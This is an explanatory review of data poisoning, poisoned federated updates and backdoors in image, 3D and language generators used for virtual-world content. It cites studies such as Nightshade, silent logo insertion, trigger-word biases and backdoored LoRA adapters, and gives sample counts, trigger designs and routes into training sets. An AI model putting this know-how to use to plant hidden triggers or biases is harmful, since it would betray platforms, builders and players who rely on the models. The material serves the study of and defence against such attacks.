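# Data Poisoning and Poisoned Gradients in the Training of AI Models for Virtual-World Content

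## How content models are trained and where an attacker can interfere

In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters some of the examples a machine-learning model learns from. The developer trains on them without noticing, and the finished model does something the attacker wanted. When several parties train one model together but keep their data to themselves, a participant can also attack the model without altering any examples, by submitting a false correction to it, called a poisoned gradient. Both attacks are relevant to virtual worlds because the companies behind those worlds now use generative models to make content for them. Virtual worlds, which much of the literature calls the "metaverse", are persistent, shared and usually 3D online environments in which people act through avatars.

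*A Survey on Metaverse* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2022), a long review of security and privacy threats, connects these attacks to virtual worlds. Its section on false data injection says that adversaries can put hostile samples into centralised training, where one organisation holds all the data, or poisoned gradients into distributed training, and that biased models will result. This one-sentence claim is an example in a list of threats, with no experiment or reference of its own to support it. The survey then says that false feedback might send an excessive voltage to a headset, or magnify a hundredfold the pain of being shot in the game Fortnite. A biased content generator would not cause either harm by itself, because a model that makes textures or avatars does not set the voltage of a headset. Some other system would have to pass the model's output to the hardware without limiting it.

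Later surveys repeat the sentence. *Metaverse Communications, Networking, Security, and Applications* (Ali, Naeem and colleagues, 2022) reorders it but keeps its content, including the painful game. *A Systematic Literature Review on Fundamental Technologies and Security Challenges* (2025) keeps the reference to voltage and widens "biased" to "biased or malfunctioning". Neither survey tests the claim, though a reader who sees it in three places could mistake it for a finding. The claim is still plausible because of how developers train these models.

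### What content models make

A content model is a generative model that makes images, 3D objects, scenes, motion, speech, text or scripts for a virtual world. *A Survey on ChatGPT* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a review from the same research group, lists avatars, assets and whole environments among the products of generative AI. Its examples are personalised skins and game scenes in Roblox, a platform on which users build games and play one another's. The metaverse survey by Wang and colleagues separates content that AI makes alone from content that it helps a person make. Its example is MetaHuman, an Epic Games project that uses AI to create lifelike characters quickly. Wang and colleagues expect such tools to spread because a virtual world can have far more people consuming content than producing it.

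*Cube*, a technical report by the Foundation AI Group at the game platform Roblox, sets out the goal of one model that supports every part of building a game: objects, scenes, characters rigged for animation, and scripts that govern how objects behave. A builder might ask for a motorbike with wings, or for a door that opens when a player carrying a gold key comes near. The second request produces code, so an attacker who poisons a script generator can change what happens in the world. Poisoning a texture generator affects only what the world displays, for example by making it look wrong or adding an advertisement.

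Wang, Pan and colleagues also list extra training samples for other models among the products. If a developer trains a new generator partly on an old one's output, a bias in the old one can pass into the new one without anyone planting it again.

### Training in one place

A developer begins with a network whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its parameters $\theta$, and with a loss function $\ell$, which measures how far the network's output on a training example $x_i$ falls from what the example calls for. The quantity to reduce is the average over all $N$ examples:

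$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta; x_i)$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ sets the step size, and repeats this many times, usually on small random batches of the data.

Each example adds its own term to the average. If an attacker has planted a share $p$ of the examples, the gradient splits into two parts:

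$$\nabla L = (1-p)\, g_{\text{honest}} + p\, g_{\text{planted}}$$

where each $g$ is the average gradient over the examples of that kind. With $p$ at one per cent the second part looks negligible, and for behaviour that thousands of honest examples also shape, it mostly is. Behaviour that few honest examples touch is another matter. Suppose that a collection of a million captioned images contains 150 lanterns, and that somebody adds 50 more, all bearing the same company's logo. The planted images make up about five in every 100,000 of the whole collection, but a quarter of the lanterns. For a request for a lantern, the second figure is the one that counts.

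Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Training takes an image $x_0$ with its caption $c$, draws some random noise $\epsilon$ and a random step number $t$, and mixes the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, so that an early step leaves the image almost intact and the last leaves almost pure noise. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image, the step number and the caption, and has to guess the noise. The loss is its average squared error:

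$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0, c, t, \epsilon}\left[\, \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

To make a new picture, the trained model starts from noise and removes its estimate of the noise, a little at a time, until an image remains. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, then decodes the result.

The formula's only standard for what a lantern looks like is the pair $(x_0, c)$, which comes from the training data. A network that minimised this loss perfectly would reproduce, for each caption, the spread of images that came with that caption in training, so a quarter of its lanterns in the invented example above would carry the logo. Real networks can reproduce a feature more or less often than it appeared in training. They blend training examples, apply patterns learned from one caption to similar captions, and sometimes barely learn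 rare examples, so only an experiment can give the actual rate.

Text generators and some 3D generators are trained with a different loss, which measures how well they predict the next token (a fragment of a word or a code for part of a shape) from the tokens before it. An attacker can interfere in the same way, because the training data determine which next token counts as correct.

### Training across many participants

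In federated learning, the training data stay with the participants, or clients, which might be headsets, game studios or whole platforms. The clients send a central server only changes to the model. The usual motive is privacy. In the metaverse survey, Wang and colleagues point out that gathering many users' private data in one place to train a model of personalised avatar appearance may intrude on those users and break rules such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. This objection has some weight because headsets can record facial expressions, eye movements and speech.

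The standard method is federated averaging. At the start of round $r$ the server sends the current parameters $\theta^{r}$ to a selected group of clients $S$. Client $k$ takes several steps of gradient descent on its own $n_k$ examples, arrives at parameters $\theta_k$, and returns the difference $\Delta_k = \theta_k - \theta^{r}$, its update. The server then adds the weighted average of the updates to the shared model:

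$$\theta^{r+1} = \theta^{r} + \sum_{k \in S} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k, \qquad n = \sum_{k \in S} n_k$$

With 100 clients that hold equal amounts of data, each update enters with a weight of one hundredth.

In centralised training, an attacker can choose an example, but the developer's code computes the gradient from it. A federated client computes the gradient itself, so a dishonest one can return any list of numbers of the right length. The formula does not limit the size of $\Delta_k$, so an attacker can scale up an update to outweigh the others. The server also relies on the client to report $n_k$ truthfully.

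The original claim therefore oversimplifies slightly in pairing samples with centralised training and gradients with distributed training, because a client in distributed training can also run the training software exactly as intended on poisoned samples. *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences in distributed training, reports the view that model poisoning (tampering with the training procedure or the updates) includes data poisoning in this setting, since poisoned data at a compromised client end up as updates anyway. This simplification is useful for a server because a rule that copes with any false update also copes with poisoned local data, though a rule that copes with poisoned local data does not necessarily cope with every false update. An honest client can also do harm. If a stranger slips poisoned samples into a studio's asset library, the studio's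 software will correctly compute a harmful update and pass any test for tampering with the software.

Some harmful contributions are not attacks. Wang and colleagues describe users who save effort during the joint training of a content recommender by contributing data that is badly aligned or very unlike everyone else's, which makes the recommendations worse. Unusual updates from careless clients, honest clients with unusual tastes, and attackers may look much alike to the server.

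Protecting participants' privacy can make poisoning harder to detect. In the ChatGPT survey, Wang and colleagues note that even a server that follows the rules can try to reconstruct a participant's private data from the gradients it receives. One remedy is secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. Wang and colleagues warn that such protections often reduce model quality or require more computing resources. Secure aggregation also prevents the server from picking out a single odd update, because it sees only the sum.

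### Who can put what where

An attacker can try to poison a content model without breaking into the developer's computers, because developers of large models collect training material from the open web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), for example, studies planted web text as a way into the training sets of language models. It runs the planted text through page scraping, text extraction and quality filtering, the steps that turn web pages into training data. Any account of the threat should include filtering, because text that a filter discards never reaches the model.

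The table lists the main entry points for an attacker in both pipelines. The first four rows apply to centralised training and the last two to federated learning, although a federated project may also start from someone else's base model.

| Entry point | Who can reach it | What they can put in | What the model's developer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages and files that the developer collects | Anyone who can publish there | Poisoned samples | The samples, often too many to read |
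| User content on the platform | Anyone with an account whose uploads the developer trains on | Poisoned samples, with their titles or tags | The samples and the account behind each |
| Data preparation | Staff, contractors, data suppliers | Altered samples or captions | The samples, and the changes if somebody logs them |
| Base models and adapters (small add-on sets of weights) from outside | Whoever trained or republished them | Weights that already contain a bias or a hidden behaviour | The weights, but often not the data behind them |
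| A client's local data | The client's users, or an intruder | Poisoned samples, which become harmful updates | The update |
| A client's software | The client's owner, or an intruder | Fabricated updates and false example counts | The update, or only the sum under secure aggregation |

### What the attacker wants

Poisoning is distinct from evasion, although metaverse surveys often discuss them together. According to *Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence-Extended Reality (AI-XR) for Metaverses* (2022), a poisoner alters the training process, whereas an evader leaves the model unchanged and gives it deceptive inputs after deployment. A prompt that tricks an unpoisoned image generator into producing a forbidden picture is evasion, because it doesn't change the generator.

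The crudest aim of poisoning is to make a model work worse for everyone. *Privacy Preservation in Artificial Intelligence and Extended Reality (AI-XR) Metaverses* (2023) lists one form of this damage, lost accuracy, among the effects of poisoned data. Accuracy applies to classifiers, which have right and wrong answers. The nearest equivalents for a generator are the quality of its output and how well the output matches the request. General damage is also the easiest to notice, because a developer who compares the new model with the previous one will see the drop and can decline to release the new model.

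A standing bias is less noticeable. The model works well, but its output favours the attacker's aims whenever it receives a certain kind of request, even if the user does nothing special. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) tested this in text generation, mostly by planting promotional material for an organisation called "Gibble" in the training set of a teacher, a model whose outputs then train a second model, the student. The attack took 25 planted samples, or 0.25% of the training set, when the promotion was confined to one kind of request, and 50 samples, or 0.5%, when it was not. Other experiments biased models towards setting children's poems in particular parts of the United States or writing code that generates less random passwords. The password case is the most relevant to virtual worlds whose builders ask a model for scripts. The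 experiments covered only text and code, so the result would need testing before it could be applied to 3D shapes.

The third aim is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present in the input. The trigger may be a word in the prompt, a pattern in a picture or, for a 3D scene, the position of the camera. Without it the model behaves normally, so a developer's ordinary tests, which hardly ever contain the trigger, do not reveal the backdoor. In the ChatGPT survey, Wang and colleagues mention backdoors separately from poisoning that merely degrades a model, a distinction worth keeping. Of the three aims, a standing bias corresponds most closely to the "biased AI models" in the metaverse survey's claim, but the two routes that survey names do not rule out the other aims.

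Experiments on biases and backdoors usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model produces what the attacker wanted. This rate means little without a second measure of how the model performs on requests the attacker meant to leave unaffected. A model that draws the attacker's logo on everything has a perfect success rate, but people would notice the attack the first time the model was demonstrated.

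### What the attacker knows and controls

An attack's success rate also depends on what the experimenters assume the attacker can do. These assumptions make up the threat model, which *Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence-Extended Reality (AI-XR) for Metaverses* defines as a statement of the attacker's ability to access and affect the training pipeline.

Attackers' knowledge of the model and its training ranges from almost nothing to almost everything. An outsider may know only that a platform trains on its users' uploads. A better-placed attacker knows the model's design or can test attacks on a published version. An attacker who controls a federated client knows even more, because the server must send the client the current parameters before it can compute an update. The attacker therefore receives an up-to-date copy of the target model in every round the client joins.

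Experiments differ in how much control they give the attacker. One difference is the share of the data the attacker controls. *Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence-Extended Reality (AI-XR) for Metaverses* gives about 1% of the training samples as typical of attacks at this stage. Another is whether the attacker can write captions and labels or only alter the samples. *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* describes an attack that adds an imperceptible watermark to some benign training examples but leaves their labels correct, so checking the labels reveals nothing. In federated learning, control depends on how many clients the attacker runs and how often the server selects them. An attacker with one headset among a million, selected once a month, has much less control than an attacker who runs one of five studios that take part in every round.

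### How Roblox trains its generator

Roblox's Cube 3D model shows which of these openings exist on a working platform. Roblox (2025) announced the model's release in March 2025, published an open version on GitHub and Hugging Face, and said that a test version of the 3D object generator would reach builders the same week. Builders can use the generator in Roblox Studio, the company's editing program, or call it from inside a game. The second option matters for poisoning because players can see the generated objects before the game's maker has checked them.

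Public information about the training data is limited and partly second-hand. According to an unofficial online summary of the Cube report, the March 2025 version of the component that turns shapes into tokens and back was trained on roughly 1.5 million 3D assets. The summary describes these as a mix of licensed or public assets and Roblox assets whose owners had opted in. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, writes on its page for a podcast interview with Stef Corazza, the head of Roblox Studio, that creators provide training data in return for free access to AI tools. The investor's page is promotional and does not cover how the company checks the data it receives.

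This training is centralised. Roblox assembles the assets in one collection and can inspect any of them, so the survey's claim about planted samples applies to Cube, but its claim about poisoned gradients would apply only if Roblox let outside parties compute updates. The most important opening for an attacker is probably the one in the second row of the table. Opting in only gives Roblox permission to use an asset, and an attacker who wants the asset in the training set will opt in. This is an inference from how Roblox gathers its data, not evidence that anyone has tried it.

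To poison 1% of a set of 1.5 million assets, an attacker would need 15,000 3D models, which is a lot to make and upload without attracting attention. At the 0.25% used in the language-model experiment, the attacker would need 3,750. But 0.25% in that experiment was only 25 samples in a set of about 10,000, and if the number of samples matters more than their share, an attacker could make enough in an afternoon. The lantern example suggests that the number needed also varies with the target, because a rare object may have only a dozen clean examples to dilute the planted ones, compared with thousands for a common object. Developers have far less 3D material to train on than text, images or video, so more kinds of object are rare and therefore easier to target.

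The open release adds an entry point that Roblox does not control. Anyone can download the published model, train it further on their own data and offer the result to game studios. A studio that uses such a copy relies on whoever trained it last, and Roblox's inspection of its own 1.5 million assets does not protect the studio from poisoned data added later.

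## How poisoned samples bias image and text generators

The number of poisoned samples an attacker needs depends less on the size of the whole dataset than on how much clean data covers the same request. A hundred planted images can therefore change what a generator produces for one word, even if it was trained on hundreds of millions of other images.

### Why a small share can be enough

The split between honest and planted examples also holds within a single concept. If $n$ honest images have captions that mention a concept $c$, and an attacker adds $m$ more, the average loss over the images of that concept is

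$$L_c(\theta) = \frac{n}{n+m}\, L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \frac{m}{n+m}\, L_{\text{poison}}(\theta)$$

As in the lantern example, the effect on requests that mention $c$ depends on the share $m/(n+m)$, not on the planted images' share of the whole dataset.

A concept might have 1,000 captioned images in a dataset of 100 million. If an attacker adds 100 poisoned images for that concept, they make up about 0.0001% of the dataset but 9.1% of the concept's images.

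For a diffusion model, the effect of that 9.1% follows from the squared-error loss. The best possible guess at the noise in a picture $x_t$ is a weighted average of the guess that suits the honest images and the guess that suits the planted ones. With $q = m/(n+m)$, it is

$$\epsilon^*(x_t, t, c) = (1-w)\,\epsilon_{\text{clean}} + w\,\epsilon_{\text{poison}}, \qquad w = \frac{q\, p_{\text{poison}}(x_t)}{(1-q)\, p_{\text{clean}}(x_t) + q\, p_{\text{poison}}(x_t)}$$

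where each $p$ measures how likely that noisy picture is to arise from an image of that kind. Generation starts from almost pure noise, which could have come from either kind of image, so at first $w$ is close to $q$. As shapes emerge, $w$ moves towards 0 or 1, and the model finishes the picture as one kind or the other. Over many requests a perfect model would produce the planted kind 9.1% of the time. Researchers have measured rates both far above and far below what this calculation predicts, and the reasons for the difference matter more to an attacker than the formula does.

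A concept with so few images is not unusual. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) counted the nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a public set of 600 million captioned images that many image generators have trained on. More than 92% of the nouns each appeared in the captions of fewer than 0.04% of the images. "Dragon" appeared in 0.049% of captions and "alien" in 0.0087%, or about 52,000. The concept in the worked example is rarer, at 0.001%, which might be realistic for a particular creature or costume from one game.

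### Corrupting one concept

Shan and colleagues began with a simple attack that used mislabelled images, such as pictures of cats with captions about dogs. They trained an image generator from scratch on a million captioned images and attacked 121 concepts, each of which had an average of 2,260 related clean images. An automatic classifier failed to recognise the requested concept in 77% of the generated images with 500 mislabelled images, and in 92% with 1,000. Human judges put the rates at 82% and 98%.

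The 500 mislabelled images were only 18% of the images related to the concept, so the mixture formula predicts far less damage than Shan and colleagues measured. Part of the gap comes from how they counted. Their 2,260 images include pictures of related things, such as puppies and wolves, whose captions may not contain the target word. They also counted as a success any picture that the classifier assigned to another concept, even if it did not show a cat.

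They also explain the effect in terms of gradients. Clean pictures of dogs vary so much in their captions, composition and content that their gradients partly cancel, whereas the gradients of poisoned images can all point in one direction. In an invented example, only a tenth of each clean gradient points in a direction that all dog pictures share, while the whole of each poisoned gradient points towards cats. A thousand clean images then pull with a strength of $1{,}000 \times 0.1 = 100$, and a hundred poisoned images pull just as hard. A network that trained for long enough would still settle near the mixture of clean and poisoned images in its data, but real training stops well before that.

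Nightshade, the attack that gives the paper its name, makes each planted image more effective. Its images look like ordinary pictures of dogs, and their captions describe them correctly. Small pixel changes that people rarely notice make the generator represent the picture internally as something else. About 50 such images gave a success rate of 70–80%, and 200 gave more than 84%. The attacker needs an open image generator to prepare the images, but it doesn't have to be the one under attack. When Shan and colleagues prepared 200 images with one model and used them against another, at least 72% of the results were still wrong.

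In the generator trained from scratch, the number of Nightshade images needed grew in proportion to the clean data and averaged about 2% of the clean images related to the concept, or 20 for a concept with 1,000 related images. Related images include those whose captions use a word of similar meaning. "Neon" appears in the captions of only 0.024% of the images in LAION-Aesthetic, but 0.93% have captions that use it or a similar word. An attacker who counted only captions containing "neon" would therefore underestimate the number of related images almost fortyfold.

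Shan and colleagues also attacked three pretrained generators: Stable Diffusion V2, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and DeepFloyd. They put the poison into an update, in which each model trained further on 100,000 new captioned images. The models had originally learned each concept from an average of 986,000 images, but if the update had the same mix of subjects, only about 160 of its images would have related to the target concept, so a few hundred false images could outnumber them. With 750 mislabelled images in the update, the simple attack succeeded 85% of the time, and Nightshade needed only about 100.

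Developers often train an existing model further because training from scratch is expensive. Shan and colleagues name NovelAI and Scenario among the companies that do this with public models and their own data. A developer who adapts an open image generator to the look of a virtual world does the same thing, usually with far fewer than 100,000 images, so an attacker has even less clean data to outweigh.

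The damage also spreads to related concepts. When 100 Nightshade images targeted one concept in SDXL, 85% of the pictures for that concept were wrong, as were 76% of the pictures for the most closely related concepts, such as "puppy" and "husky" for "dog". The rate for distant concepts was 5%, no worse than an unpoisoned model's. A platform therefore could not solve the problem by replacing "dog" with "hound" in users' requests.

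Later training on clean data removes the effect only slowly. A model poisoned with 500 images still gave wrong pictures 84% of the time after training on 200,000 additional clean images. Damaging the model as a whole takes far more poisoned images. When Shan and colleagues attacked 250 concepts at once, with 100 images each, SDXL scored worse than a 2017 generator on both image quality and how well the images matched the prompt. Those 25,000 images made up a fifth of the update's training data, a share that few outsiders could supply.

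Shan and colleagues built Nightshade for artists and companies who want to discourage developers from training on their work without permission. They released it as an application, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days. A virtual-world developer who scrapes artwork from the web may therefore collect poisoned images from people who only want to keep their work out of training sets.

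### Inserting a logo without a trigger

Users who would complain about a wrong picture may not complain about a correct one that contains an advertisement. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an image generator would add a company's logo to its pictures when nothing in the prompt called for one.

Researchers fine-tuned SDXL (trained it further on a small set of images) with pictures that all contained the same toy and captions that never mentioned it. The toy then appeared in every picture the model made, including one of a campfire. When captions mention a toy, the model can link it to that word, but without such a word it learns to include the toy in any picture.

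Jang and colleagues then used an automated process to blend logos into existing images, on objects where a logo would look natural, and left the captions unchanged. They tested eight invented logos on two sets of images: pictures made with Midjourney, and tarot cards used to teach models an artistic style. The poisoned models kept their quality, and on the Midjourney set, the score for how well pictures matched their prompts moved only from 0.314 to 0.313. Reviewers shown a mix of 25 altered and 25 original training images rejected few of the altered ones.

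However, the attacker must poison a very large share of the training set unless they tie the logo to a word. For models fine-tuned on the Midjourney set, the table gives the percentage of generated pictures that contained the logo.

| Share of the fine-tuning set with the logo | Any request, no trigger word | Logo placed on backpacks, request mentions "backpack" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | not reported | 8.5% |
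| 5% | not reported | 48.5% |
| 10% | not reported | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | not reported |
| 100% | 45.0% | not reported |

The loss split explains the difference between the columns. A logo meant for every request competes with the whole fine-tuning set, while a logo on backpacks competes only with other backpacks. In the middle column, the rate is less than half the share for most of the range, and even a model fine-tuned on a set in which every image has the logo produces it only 45% of the time. A likely reason is that the logo covers a small part of the picture. The squared error is averaged over the whole image, so leaving out the logo adds little to it.

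The risk from poisoned samples depends on who assembles the training data. Jang and colleagues imagine an attacker who publishes a complete, attractive dataset on a sharing site such as Hugging Face or Civitai, where a creator downloads it to train a model. Because the attacker controls the whole dataset, it is reasonable to assume that 100% of its images are poisoned. On a platform that trains on uploads from millions of accounts, nobody is likely to control 25% of the images. An advertiser on such a platform would do better to choose one kind of object, such as backpacks or drinks cans, and try to supply a large share of the images of it.

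### Attaching a bias to ordinary words

The same approach works with features that are harder to recognise as an attack than a logo. In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) trained versions of Stable Diffusion to add an unrequested feature when a prompt contained two particular words, such as "doctor" and "reading". They chose everyday words so that honest users would trigger the effect without knowing it. The pictures still show what the user asked for, and the bias affects only details the user left open, such as a person's age, sex or clothing.

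Each attack used 400 poisoned images, whose captions did not mention the added feature. Naseh and colleagues made them with commercial AI services for about \$13 to \$18. The fine-tuning data also included ordinary images for each word on its own, to teach the model not to react to one word alone. For each bias, they wrote 300 varied prompts and generated 6,000 pictures. They used a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to check each picture for the feature. In a separate comparison on 500 images, its results were close to those of human judges.

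| Words in the prompt | Added feature | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | Bald, with a red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% |
| president, writing | Yellow wall | 13.5% | 50.2% |
| professor, cinematic | Female professor | 8.6% | 68.5% |
| doctor, reading | Dark-skinned doctor | 18.2% | 80.8% |
| Einstein, writing | Top hat | 6.9% | 47.4% |
| Chinese, eating | Old person | 43.9% | 68.8% |

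Naseh and colleagues summarise the increase as four- to eightfold, which fits four of the six rows. The yellow wall appears 3.7 times as often, and the last row rises only 1.6 times because the clean model already drew old people in 44% of those pictures. A ratio is not very informative when the clean rate is high. The last row also shows that a bias the model already had can hide an attack, since someone who saw too many old faces might blame the original training data.

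The attack also affects prompts that contain only one of its two trigger words, "professor" and "cinematic". On these prompts, the share of female professors rose from an average of 15% to 49%, while it hardly changed on prompts with neither word. In practice, the attack falls somewhere between a backdoor and a standing bias, and its effect on prompts with one trigger word makes it easier to notice by comparing the model with an earlier version.

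Word pairs also help the attacker because images that match both words can be scarce even when each word is common in the dataset, which leaves few clean images to counteract the poisoned ones. Naseh and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned images, and generated their own images because they did not find enough suitable ones for their attacks.

A single word can be enough to trigger commercial bias in an image generator. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) describes controlled experiments that tied "burger", "coffee" and "drink" to images branded by McDonald's, Starbucks and Coca-Cola. In a virtual world, such a bias could turn every café that builders generate into an unpaid advertisement. Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025) show similar planted stereotypes in Stable Diffusion V2 in *AutoDebias* and present a method to reduce them.

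### How planted samples reach a training set

An attacker who has made 100 or 400 images must still get them into the training set. This is easier than it sounds on the open web, because many large datasets list web addresses and captions instead of storing images. Each developer downloads the images separately, perhaps years after the dataset's makers compiled the list. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that a page may hold a harmless picture when the curators index it and a poisoned one when a developer downloads it. Whoever controls the page at download decides what the developer receives, and no review of the original collection can reveal the change.

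Carlini and colleagues also studied datasets built from periodic snapshots of sites that volunteers edit. Moderators might remove a malicious edit within minutes, but if the edit arrives just before the snapshot, the dataset keeps it. The researchers examined both attacks on ten popular datasets and concluded that an attacker could guarantee that planted examples would appear in them. At the time, they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a dataset of this kind. They also added a check to a popular download program to verify that the downloaded file matches the indexed one.

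A platform that stores its users' uploads on its own servers can train on exactly the files it reviewed, which avoids the problem of pages that change after review. But the uploader usually writes the title and tags, which may become the caption. The uploader cannot choose which files the platform trains on. If a platform used one upload in twenty, an attacker who wanted 100 poisoned images in the training set would have to upload about 2,000, and spread them over enough accounts to avoid notice. Attacks that need few samples, such as Nightshade, are therefore more practical here than an attack that needs a logo to appear in a quarter of the set.

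### Do larger datasets need more poison?

Nightshade needs more poisoned images as the training set grows, provided that the number of clean images of the targeted concept grows too. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute (the UK's national institute for data science and AI) obtained a different result for language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant, although the largest dataset was more than forty times the size of the smallest. As a share of the training data, the largest model therefore needed about a fortieth as much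 poison as the smallest. The researchers saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

The two results can be reconciled if the amount of poison needed depends on how much honest data mentions the same thing, rather than on the size of the whole dataset. This explanation is an inference from the two sets of experiments. A backdoor can use a trigger that hardly ever occurs in honest text, so $n$ is close to zero and the poisoned share $m/(n+m)$ is close to 1 however large the rest of the dataset becomes. The attacker only has to supply enough examples for the model to learn the connection. Nightshade targets words such as "dog", which have more honest examples in a larger dataset.

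The finding applies most directly to dialogue. A computer-controlled character that talks with players often runs on a language model, which a studio might fine-tune on a few thousand lines of its own writing. Players type part of the model's input, so an attacker who has planted a rare phrase in the training data can log in and type it to the character without waiting for someone else to use it.

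Script generators are also language models, but their users are mostly builders who would never type a strange phrase by accident. An attacker who wants to put weak code into other people's games therefore needs a trigger that builders use naturally, and for any natural request, clean scripts in the training data will counteract the poisoned ones. The experiment in *Cascading Adversarial Bias* produced biases on ordinary requests, but it did not show how the number of poisoned samples needed grows with the size of the training set.

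Naseh and colleagues ran a smaller test of the same question for images. They mixed 400 poisoned images into each of several fine-tuning sets, ranging from 10,000 to 200,000 images. Even in the largest set, where only 0.2% of the images were poisoned, the bias remained well above that of a clean model. This agrees with the language-model result, but the test covered only fine-tuning, and 200,000 images is far fewer than the hundreds of millions on which Stable Diffusion first trained.

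### Poisoned adapters

Many creators never assemble a training set. They download an adapter that somebody else has trained, usually a LoRA (short for "low-rank adaptation"), and load it into a public image generator to get a certain character or art style. A LoRA leaves a weight matrix $W$ of the original model unchanged and adds a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \alpha B A$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, $B$ might have only eight columns and $A$ only eight rows. The adapter then stores 16,000 numbers instead of a million, so people can share it as a small file. The factor $\alpha$ sets how strongly the adapter acts. The adapter's rank, eight in this example, limits how complicated a change it can make.

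An adapter's small number of trainable parameters hinders simple poisoning. In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to make adapters that draw a car for "car" but something else, such as a cat, for "cool car". When they poisoned 30% of the training images and trained in the normal way, the backdoor worked in only 5.4% of cases on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.9% on SDXL. The two phrases are so close in meaning that the clean and poisoned examples pull the few parameters in opposite directions. When Lyu and colleagues changed the training objective to separate the two phrases in the model's internal representation of text, success rose to 99.8% and 99.6%.

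So for this kind of backdoor, an attacker who slips samples into an honest creator's training set is much weaker than one who trains the adapter and gives it away. This weakness does not protect adapters in general. In the branding experiments, Jang and colleagues attacked adapters through data alone and got their logo into almost half the backpack pictures by poisoning 5% of the training set. But their adapters had a rank of 128, far above the 4 to 16 that Lyu and colleagues describe as typical, and adding a logo to a backpack is easier for an adapter to learn than replacing a car with a cat.

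Adapter-sharing sites offer a large audience. In *Customization under Fire*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) cite a case study by the cloud company Runpod, which found that Civitai trained 868,069 adapters a month. Users choose among adapters by preview pictures, ratings and download counts. Chen and colleagues say the platforms check the pictures and text that come with an adapter but lack tools to scan its weights. The researchers designed two attacks that exploit this gap. One ties general words to propaganda or promotion, and the other hides an ability to generate forbidden content, which only someone with a secret key can unlock.

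In tests on Civitai and the Chinese site Liblib, the researchers report success rates of about 100%, and neither platform detected the adapters. They have since reported the problem to both. Creators often merge several adapters into a new one and upload the result. Most worryingly, the hidden behaviour still worked almost every time after more than five merges. A studio could therefore receive a compromised adapter from a creator who acted in good faith. If the studio then let players send prompts to its generator, anyone with the secret key could produce forbidden images inside the game.

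Checking each adapter separately may not be enough either. *LoRango* (2026) presents pairs of adapters that each work as described, but one leaves a faint signal inside the network and the other reacts to it. The adapters produced the attacker's content in 2.8–4.6% of pictures when loaded alone, but in 97.9% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 98.7% on SDXL when loaded together, with no trigger word in the prompt. The attack still succeeded at least 87% of the time when the user also loaded four unrelated adapters. It requires the user to choose both adapters in the pair, but an attacker could encourage that by publishing them as a set, such as a character and matching armour.

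Most of these success rates come from the attacks' own designers, and they can vary with the test. In *LoRango*'s comparison, the single-adapter attack by Lyu and colleagues reached 90.3% on SDXL, compared with 99.6% in the original paper, though either rate would be high enough to be useful to an attacker.

### Poison passed on in generated data

A poisoned generator can also harm other models trained on its output. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh model on images from one poisoned to insert a logo, and the fresh model produced the logo too. The more often the logo appeared in the first model's images, the better it carried over to the second model.

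*TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) studies how a poisoned image generator affects classifiers trained on its output. The attacker trains a diffusion model for a specialised task and publishes it on a model-sharing site, where someone downloads it to produce extra training images. When asked for one particular class, the generator sometimes returns an image of a different class with a small mark on it, without any signal from the attacker at the time. It behaves normally for all other classes. A classifier trained on these images learns to confuse the two classes when the mark is present.

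They tested this on CIFAR10, a standard set of tiny photographs, and on two sets of traffic signs. These generators take a class name as input rather than a written description. The attack on the classifier succeeded in 80–100% of test cases, depending on the dataset, with the standard image-generation method, and in 54–99% with a faster method that practitioners often prefer. The classifiers' accuracy on unmarked images stayed within about two percentage points of the clean baseline, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack.

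For the set of Canadian and American traffic signs, only 2.7% of the images generated for the targeted class under the standard method carried the backdoor. Aiken and colleagues generated 1,000 images per class, so about 27 backdoored images were enough for a 100% success rate. The faster method produced slightly more backdoored images, 3.9%, but its success rate was only 54%, so the number of backdoored images does not determine the success rate by itself.

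The mark in these experiments was a bright magenta square, which Aiken and colleagues chose because a program could find it easily. A person looking through the images of the targeted class would probably notice it. The researchers suggest that a real attacker could use a subtler mark, but they did not measure how well one would work. This could happen in a virtual world if an operator trained its moderation filter on generated pictures of banned items. Images from a poisoned generator might then train the filter to let an item through whenever it carried a certain sticker, and the operator's own content model would show no fault.

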